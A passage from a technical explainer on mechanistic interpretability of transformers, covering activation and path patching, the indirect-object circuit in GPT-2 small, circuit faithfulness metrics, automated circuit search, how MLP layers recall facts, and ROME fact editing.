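The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other, and each later angle is the smallest among directions orthogonal to those already used. Two planes that meet at a right angle share a line, so their angles are 0° and 90° and their PK is 1. For heads of dimension 64, PK runs from 0 to 64. Random subspaces in GPT-2 small would have a PK of about $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$, with a standard deviation near 0.11. PK varies more than this for real weights, even in pairings with little apparent structure, so Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against treating the random distribution as a strict significance test.

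In a two-layer attention-only model, PK was high for both of the previous-token heads paired with the strongest induction head, while the composition score was high for only one of them. In GPT-2 small, PK also linked head 4.11 to induction heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by each measure and checked how well the top of the ranking picked out the 36 heads with known roles. On a scale where 1 is perfect, PK averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. PK also scored higher in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190). Part of this advantage comes from leaving out half of the matrices, since a plain composition score between $W_O$ and $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ reached 0.222 in Qwen. Using $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately also avoids a problem that Merullo and colleagues had with rotary embeddings, which leave a head without a single QK matrix.

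PK has the opposite weakness to the component scores. It can miss a channel that uses a single direction, because such a channel adds at most 1 to a score that can reach 64. In GPT-2 small, almost none of the strongest PK links for value composition were between heads with known roles, and the link from head 3.0 to the inhibition heads was not among the strongest. An analyst looking for the origin of an error would therefore need both measures, and would still have to run the model to learn what a connection carries.

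## How a proposed circuit is tested

A high composition score or projection kernel shows that one head could pass information to another, but not whether it does so on a given prompt or whether the model's answer depends on it. To find out, researchers change activations during a run and measure the effect on the output.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that are as similar as possible but have different correct answers. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next token is " Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt, where the correct next token is " John". Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other.

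1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit of " Mary" minus the logit of " John", $m_{\text{clean}}$.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, record the same difference, $m_{\text{corr}}$, and save all activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but replace one component's output with the saved one. Later layers work as usual on the changed stream. Record $m_{\text{patched}}$.

The normalised effect is

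$$\frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corr}}}$$

It is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the patch has the same effect as changing the prompt.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran this kind of experiment on GPT-2 small. The average difference on clean prompts was 3.55. The corrupted prompts swap the roles of the names, so by symmetry their average should be about −3.55. Four of the model's 144 heads are inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name. Patching the outputs of these four heads reversed the model's preference, bringing the difference to −3.16. The normalised effect is therefore $(3.55 + 3.16)/7.10 \approx 0.95$.

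Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by restoring clean activations during a corrupted run. This tests whether an activation is sufficient for the answer, while corrupting an activation tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, but restoring one brings back the whole answer.

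A patched head may affect the logits directly or by changing what later heads do. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. To measure how an earlier head affects the answer through the query of head 9.9, for example, they would:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
2. Run the original prompt with every head frozen at its original output, except the earlier head, which gets its output from the other prompt. Record the query that head 9.9 would compute from the resulting stream.
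3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only that query to the recorded one, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the heads blocks every route through a third head. Routes through MLP layers stay open, because the procedure recomputes those layers.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Patching in an activation from another prompt is also called resample ablation. The alternatives include zeros, an average over many prompts, and random noise added to the embeddings, which Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to trace facts. These choices ask different questions. Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit of both names because a name is likely to come next, plus 1 for the right name and minus 1 for the wrong one. The numbers below are invented:

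| Ablation | Added to " Mary" | Added to " John" | Change in logit of " Mary" | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | – | – |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −5 | −2 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| Resample | 3 | 5 | −2 | −4 |

Zero ablation removes all of a component's output, including the information that the next token should be a name. Mean ablation keeps that information and removes only what varies between prompts. Resampling replaces the right information with wrong information, so the logit difference falls twice as far as it does under mean ablation.

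The choice of ablation method can decide which connections belong to the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* using Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a transformer's weights. One compiled model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head takes only position information directly from the input, and this information is the same for every text. Resampling the connection therefore changes nothing, so by that test it isn't part of the circuit, but zero ablation removes the position information, so by that test it is essential.

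An earlier evaluation of three automatic search methods treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct, although the methods used resampling, and all three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues applied each method to individual connections and scored it against the resampling circuit, all three recovered that circuit perfectly.

### The indirect-object circuit

In the indirect-object task, a sentence introduces two names and repeats one, and the model must supply the other. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, with an average difference of 3.56. This standard is lenient because a third word may score higher than both names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on a different set of prompts.

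Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards with path patching, finding the heads that affect the output, then the heads that affect those. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes. The table uses the clean prompt above:

| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | " went" | First " John" | Records which token came before |
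| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second " John" | First " John" | Signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second " John" | " went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | " to" | Second " John" | Steers name movers away from " John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | " to" | " Mary" | Raises the logit of " Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | " to" | " Mary" | Lowers the logit of " Mary" |
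| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | " to" | Varies | Mostly replaces missing name movers |

Information about the repetition first appears at the second " John". The inhibition heads move it to " to" through value composition, and it then enters the name movers' queries. The name movers attend to " Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy it. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the loss when the prediction is wrong. The induction heads, which predict the next token in simpler settings, instead help to mark where the repeated name first occurred.

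The inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position. To compare the effects of these two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their outputs on altered prompts. Using random names in the same positions reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing only the position signal reduced it to −0.99, so position matters more.

On this account, the model avoids whichever name is repeated, so repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day". The wrong name then scored higher than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With a control sentence that repeated "John" instead, this happened in 0.4% of cases. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that the inhibition heads also attend to the extra "Mary", which their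 analysis doesn't cover.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit against three criteria, replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output over prompts with three different names. Averages over the original prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated.

**Faithfulness** is how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's. The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, which is 87% of the model's 3.56.

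A circuit meets the **completeness** criterion if it still performs like the full model when the same heads are removed from both. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit, then $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, so it isn't clear what the circuit lacks.

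The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit matters. For example, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24 without any inhibition heads and 1.01 with head 8.10 put back. Every head changed the difference by at least 1% of its original value when a set of other heads, chosen separately for each head, was removed.

A circuit with half as many heads was about as faithful as the full one but did worse on the ordinary completeness tests, so faithfulness alone is a weak test. All of these figures were measured with the MLP layers intact. Removing either the first MLP layer or all the others together reverses the sign of the logit difference. The 26 heads therefore explain how the information moves, but they can't do the task without the MLP layers.

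### Self-repair

Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, although Wang and colleagues had expected the model to fail. Several of the eight backup heads, which had mostly made small contributions before, became the main contributors. Negative head 10.7 began to favour the right name. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy, but they didn't test this.

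Because of this self-repair, a component that the model normally relies on can look unimportant when it is ablated. Similarly, removing the head that wrote a wrong answer may leave the answer in place. Path patching avoids part of the problem because it freezes the later heads, so they can't react. It measures what a head contributes in the normal run, but it can't predict what the model would do without that head. To find that out, an analyst has to let the later heads respond and remove groups of heads together, as the completeness test does.

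### Different circuits for one task

A model trained only on this task can solve it with a much smaller circuit. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* used prompts with a fixed layout and only six possible names. A one-layer model with one head gave each name in the prompt a probability of about one half, while a one-layer model with two heads was always right. One of the two heads added roughly the sum of the directions for the right and wrong names, $r + w$, and the other added roughly their difference, $r - w$. Their outputs summed to roughly $2r$, without any composition between heads.

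The paper suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than the task needs because those models learn many tasks at once. The comparison is only weak evidence for this, because the small model trained on all 60 possible sequences, with the names always in the same three positions, whereas GPT-2 small learned from ordinary text. But it does show that two models can do the same task with different circuits, so the finding of 26 heads applies to GPT-2 small and may not apply to other models that identify indirect objects.

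Even within one model, the circuit can depend on the prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces each prompt separately. For each head in the trace, the method splits the outputs of earlier components into pieces along the singular directions of the head's QK matrix. It then removes the most influential pieces until the attention weight being traced falls below a threshold. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits formed two clusters, depending on whether the right name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of smaller clusters, which followed the template's wording.

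Head 9.9 copied the right name in both of GPT-2 small's clusters, but the signals it received at " to" pointed in partly opposite directions. When the right name came second, earlier heads marked it with a signal automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the labels described more general cues about sentence structure. A list of heads averaged over all prompts would not show this difference.

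A language model generated the labels, so the paper calls them suggestive. The method shows what caused each attention weight, but not what caused the answer or what made an MLP layer write a signal. The comparison also included only prompts that the model answered correctly. A wrong answer may come from the usual circuit with a bad input or from a different circuit, and an analyst can't assume which.

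### Scores that depend on the method

The 87% figure for the indirect-object circuit also depends on the method of measurement. Wang and colleagues described connections between heads, but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, and the median score rose well above 100%. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and so did ablating every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's description. Some combinations gave scores below zero. Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first in the opening clause, which fits the later evidence of two clusters.

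The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives $2/2.25 \approx 89\%$. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives about 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. When Miller and colleagues scored prompts individually, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent.

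Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, not that circuits are meaningless. In their view, someone who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name should use zero ablation, while someone who takes that mechanism for granted should use averages. They recommend testing connections with connection-level ablations and reporting the full procedure. These recommendations answer much of the objection if researchers choose the procedure before they see the score, but the variation between prompts remains even when the method is fixed.

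### Several circuits that fit equally well

A harder problem is that different explanations may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two formulas give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

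Méloux and colleagues found 85 subnetworks that reproduced the output perfectly. On average, each allowed 535.8 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They tested each match causally, by checking whether patching the neurons had the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed, with a combined 159 perfect matches.

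Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the subnetwork search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

One reply is that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously, and it works for someone who only wants to correct an output. It works less well for someone who wants to know why an answer was wrong, since two explanations may attribute the error to different components. Another reply is to demand more of a circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out an explanation in these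 experiments, but one could require a circuit to account for all of the network's states and require a reason for each omission. Wang and colleagues' completeness test partly does this. When two parallel paths each suffice, a circuit with only one of them fails the test, while a circuit with both passes.

The experiments used tiny networks without attention, so they don't show how many rival explanations would fit a language model. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

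### Automated search

Finding the indirect-object circuit took a lot of manual work. Later methods automate the search for components but not their interpretation. ACDC (automated circuit discovery), from Conmy and colleagues in 2023, starts at the output and works backwards. It resamples one connection at a time and permanently removes it if the output barely changes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, so the search takes many runs even in a small model.

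Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If $a$ is an activation and $m$ the metric, then

$$m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{clean}} \approx (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_a m$$

The estimate fails where the model is far from linear. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the correct token's score is 10 higher than the other's on the clean prompt and 2 lower on the corrupted one. The attention weight on the correct token falls from nearly 1 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The gradient at the clean prompt gives an estimate of only −0.0005, because the softmax is almost flat there. Integrated gradients average the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted activations. With five evenly spaced points ending at the corrupted value, the estimate is −0.97, much closer to the actual change.

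Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compare such methods on four models and four tasks. They normalise a circuit's score so that 0 corresponds to a model with everything ablated and 1 to the full model, and compute it for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One of their metrics, CPR, rewards high scores, and therefore favours components that help with the task. The other, CMD, is the average distance of the score from 1. It is more useful for studying errors, because a circuit has to include harmful components to match the model. The table shows CMD, where 0 is best:

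| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Indirect object, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Same, with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
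| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. Scoring connections worked far better than scoring whole components, since including a component means including all its outgoing connections. Exact patching did surprisingly poorly outside GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests each connection separately, and the separate effects may not predict the effect of removing many connections together. On Llama-3.1, all three attribution methods in the table did worse on the difficult science questions than on identifying indirect objects.

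Another test used a model built with a known indirect-object circuit. On a scale where 1 means that a method ranks every true connection above every false one, the best method scored 0.81. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. A low CMD shows that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but the method that found it may still misidentify some of the connections the model uses.

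Newer methods mostly change how the effects are estimated. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) replaces the usual gradient computation with one that allows for interactions between components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces integrated gradients with RelP, and reports that it works well for connections between heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1. Its scores for competing methods come from the original benchmark paper. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns its attributions by training. It tuned and reran the gradient-based baselines, and added tests on individual neurons and learned features. Scores from different papers may therefore differ because of tuning as well as method.

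All of these methods need a numerical measure of the behaviour they explain. In the indirect-object task, the logit difference between two names is an obvious choice, but many errors have no single right and wrong token to compare. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which studies a bias towards values mentioned earlier, checked that its metric tracked the bias in the model's behaviour before searching for a circuit.

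## How MLP layers store facts and how they are recalled

To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model has to produce "Paris" from its weights, whereas in the indirect-object task it only has to select and copy the answer from the prompt. Most research on how models recall such facts has started with the MLP layers, because they hold most of the weights.

### Neurons as keys and values

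Let $k_i$ be row $i$ of an MLP layer's $W_{\text{in}}$ and $v_i$ column $i$ of its $W_{\text{out}}$. Multiplying out the layer's formula gives one term for each neuron:

$$W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, x) = \sum_i g(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ measures how well the residual vector matches a pattern, and the neuron adds $v_i$ to the stream in proportion to the result. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) call $k_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, because the layer resembles a memory that looks up entries by their keys. These are separate from the keys and values in attention heads. Neuron activations also don't have to sum to 1 as attention weights do, so a strong match for one neuron doesn't reduce the activations of the others.

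Ignoring the final normalisation, a neuron's direct effect on the logit of token $t$ is $g(k_i \cdot x)\,(u_t \cdot v_i)$. For example, a ReLU neuron might have key $(1,1,-1)$ and value $(0,1,-1)$, with the unembedding vectors used earlier: $(1,1,0)$ for " Paris", $(1,0,1)$ for " Lyon" and $(0,0,1)$ for " the". If the residual stream is $(2,1,1)$, the activation is $2 + 1 - 1 = 2$ and the neuron writes $(0,2,-2)$, which raises the logit of " Paris" by 2 and lowers the other two by 2 each. If the stream is $(0,1,2)$, the dot product is $-1$, so the ReLU returns 0 and the neuron writes nothing. The neuron's weights determine which logits it can raise or lower, and the input determines only by how much.

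To find out what trained neurons respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a 16-layer model. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of those texts. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65 to 80% of the texts. In the first nine layers, the texts often shared only their last word, such as "substitutes". In later layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

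The values were harder to interpret. The researchers multiplied each value by the unembedding to find its highest-scoring token, then compared this with the token that followed the text that activated the neuron most strongly. In the first ten layers, the two almost never matched. The match rate then rose to 3.5%, which is still low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. For one of the clearest neurons, in layer 15, the highest-scoring token was "part", which came next in 92% of the 50 texts that activated it most strongly, for example after "owing in large".

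A single neuron rarely determines a layer's output. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any of its neurons. The students saw only each neuron's strongest activations, so a neuron may respond to other things when weakly active.

### From name to answer

These neurons mostly predict words from the text just before them. Recalling a fact about the Eiffel Tower takes several steps at two positions:

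| Stage | Position | Main components | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the name | " Tower" | Early attention heads | Information about "Eiffel" joins information about " Tower" |
| Enriching the subject | " Tower" | Early and middle MLP layers | The layers add attributes such as " Paris", " France" and " iron" |
| Carrying the relation | " of" | Attention heads | Information that the answer is a city arrives |
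| Extracting the attribute | " of" | Later attention heads | A head attends to " Tower" and writes " Paris" |

The model has to combine the words of the name first because " Tower" could belong to many landmarks. A neuron can detect a combination of words if it has a bias, a constant added before the nonlinearity. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes this bias in its formula for the layer. Suppose "Eiffel" and " Tower" each add 1 to a ReLU neuron's input, and the bias is −1.5. The neuron's activation is 0.5 when both words are present and 0 when only one is.

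The evidence for the other three stages comes mainly from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each, all of which the model completed correctly. To find when information reaches the last position, they stopped that position from attending to certain words across several neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle to upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation therefore arrives before the attribute, as one would expect if the last position uses the relation to select from the information at the subject's position.

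To see what that position holds, they applied the logit lens to it and measured what share of the top 50 tokens occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's token embeddings gave only 4% in GPT-2, so later components added most of these attributes. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position reduced the share by about 88%, whereas doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

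The last stage mostly depends on attention. For 68% of the facts in GPT-2, at least one attention layer wrote a vector whose top token was the model's answer at the last position, compared with 31% for MLP layers. At the subject's position, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads do more than pass on what is already prominent. Some heads also appear to store facts. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose OV table, computed from plain token embeddings, linked a token of the subject to the answer among its ten largest entries.

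The logit lens is only approximate in early layers, so part of the rise in attributes could come from the readout becoming more accurate in later layers. Geva and colleagues think this can't explain the whole trend. The scheme also describes only successful recall, and for about a third of the facts, no attention layer visibly extracted the answer.

### Several contributions to one answer

Extraction also turns out to be less selective than the table suggests. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined it in Pythia-2.8B by splitting direct logit attribution by source. Since a head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, position $j$ contributes

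$$u_t \cdot (A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j)$$

to the logit of token $t$. This separates what a head reads from the subject from what it reads from the relation.

In subject heads, the subject contributes at least ten times as much as the relation to the head's effect on the right answer. These heads write the same attributes of a subject whatever the question is. For example, on "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the logit of " basketball". In relation heads, the relation contributes at least ten times as much as the subject. After "has the capital city", they raise the logits of many cities, and the subject makes little difference. Mixed heads read from both the subject and the relation. The MLP layers at the last position act much like relation heads, raising the logits of many possible answers without favouring the right one.

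The right answer wins because it belongs to both sets. With invented numbers:

| Source | " Paris" | " France" | " Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read from the subject | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Read from the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The subject alone leaves " Paris" and " France" tied, and the relation alone leaves " Paris" and " Rome" tied. Together they give " Paris" a probability of 84% among the three. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that models tend to use such sums because several simple circuits in parallel need fewer steps than one precise lookup. Wrong answers get some probability too, but the softmax keeps it small as long as the correct answer's logit is far above theirs. Their dataset was small and handwritten, and they counted an answer as correct if its logit was among the ten highest, although it usually ranked first.

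The circuit works in only one direction. It enriches the subject and extracts the attribute, so training on "A is B" strengthens the path from A to B but not the path from B to A. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", though they call their evidence indirect.

### Causal tracing

The focus on MLP layers at the subject's last token goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The paper uses causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds random noise to the subject's token embeddings, instead of using a second prompt, and then restores clean activations. On "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, the noise lowers the probability of " Seattle", and the researchers measure how much of that probability returns when they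 restore one clean activation.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject's token embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

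Restoring a vector could help recover the answer because the vector already contains it or because later MLP layers use the vector to look it up. To tell these apart, Meng and colleagues restored the stream while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. Restoring early layers then had almost no effect, but restoring later layers worked about as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not have this effect. The middle MLP layers therefore add something the early stream lacks, which fits the enrichment stage.

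This pattern may not hold in all model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT-based models, but traced factual associations in Qwen-based models more to attention than to MLP layers.

### Rewriting a fact

If a middle MLP layer stores the fact, changing its weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They treat the layer's $W_{\text{out}}$ as a memory in which a key is the whole vector of neuron activations, not the input weights of one neuron. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they compute two vectors:

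1. The key $k_*$ is the average activation vector at the last token of "Space Needle", after various random openings.
2. The value $v_*$ is an output for the layer that makes the model answer " Paris". An optimiser searches for it, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".

The new matrix has to send $k_*$ to $v_*$ and otherwise change as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ are the keys already in use and $C = KK^T$, the solution is

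$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^T}{(C^{-1} k_*)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key, the output moves by some fraction of the correction $v_* - W k_*$. For example, let $k_* = (1,1)$ and let $C$ have 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so that existing keys lie mostly along the first direction. The fraction for a key $(a, b)$ is then $0.1a + 0.9b$. A key $(1,0)$, which lies along the first direction, gets only 10% of the correction, compared with 50% without $C$.

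To evaluate the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and similar subjects. The table shows results for 7,500 of them on GPT-2 XL. In the first two columns of figures, a success means that the false answer is more probable than the true one. In the last, it means that the true answer is still more probable for similar subjects, which the edit should leave alone:

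| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the false answer to similar subjects, and limiting its changes to the weights made it fail on paraphrases. ROME mostly avoided both problems, but it edits one fact at a time and only in one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle." The model also generates false details to go with an edit. After ROME made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

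*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the rank-one form of a weight edit can reveal the edited layer.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues thought ROME's success confirmed their tracing results, since on average both pointed to the middle layers at the subject's last token. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked whether this also holds for individual facts. Tracing placed many of the 652 facts studied in GPT-J outside the layers that people usually edit. If tracing shows where to intervene, editing a given layer should work better for facts with a large tracing effect there.

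The tracing effect did not predict edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Success varied little within most layers, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues found the same result with other measures of success, including tests on paraphrases and similar subjects.

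"Does Localization Inform Editing?" also tested tasks that seemed closer to causal tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained. The link was clearest when the model was trained to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, which imitates the tracing experiment. Even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

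The result undermines the common argument that a successful edit shows where the model stored a fact. ROME can override a fact by editing a layer where tracing finds little sign of it, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If several layers together add 4 to the logit of " Seattle", an edit to another layer that adds 8 to the logit of " Paris" can make the model predict " Paris" without changing those layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to.

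Hase and colleagues still accept that MLP outputs at the subject's last token matter for recall, and they note that the editing method ROME works better on average at that token than at others. Their results do not refute causal tracing as an account of what happens during a run. Tracing a false answer to certain layers may reveal its cause, but the best place to correct it could still be elsewhere. Their experiments cover short factual prompts in two models of up to 6 billion parameters.

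### A lookup that resists explanation

None of this explains how an MLP layer gets from a name to an attribute. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to find out for one narrow type of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport Pythia 2.8B predicted with a probability above 50%. They then simplified the model step by step while checking how accurately it chose among the three sports.

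Head L16H20 extracts the fact by attending to the last token of the name and writing the sport. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier built from this head's OV matrix and the unembeddings of the three sports lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%.

The same classifier already reached about 90% accuracy on the residual stream at layer 6. It worked nearly as well when the prompt contained only the name, so the model looks up the sport even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Removing the attention layers from layer 2 onwards reduced accuracy only slightly. The remaining stack of MLP layers, combined with the simplified extraction, reached 85% at layer 6 and up to 94% with more layers.

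The first two layers combine the parts of the name. For two-token names, the team could replace this step with the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, with a modest loss of accuracy.

This account identifies the input and output of the lookup in MLP layers 2 to 6, but not which neurons recognise which athlete or how. One likely reason is that the lookup follows no general rule. Nothing about the tokens of a name implies a sport, so a complete description may have to list the athletes one by one. Superposition makes even that list hard to read, since many neurons can contribute to the lookup for one athlete and each neuron can contribute for many athletes. An analyst can therefore narrow a wrong sport down to these five layers, but cannot tell which step inside them failed.

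### How many facts fit

The view of MLP weights as a memory also gives a rough idea of how much they can hold. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a construction by Bietti and colleagues in which a single matrix stores how likely each token is to follow each other token, as a weighted sum of products of output and input vectors. The construction relies on the vectors being nearly perpendicular. For facts with keys $k_i$ and answer directions $u_{a(i)}$, a matrix of the same form is

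$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_{a(i)}\, k_i^T$$

Reading out fact $j$ gives the right answer plus interference from the other facts:

$$W k_j = u_{a(j)} + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, u_{a(i)}$$

Assume that all vectors are random and of length 1, with $m$ entries in each key and $d$ in each answer. The right answer then gets a logit of about 1. For a wrong answer, each of the $N$ facts adds a product of two small dot products, with a variance of about $1/m \cdot 1/d$. The noise is therefore about

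$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{m\,d}}$$

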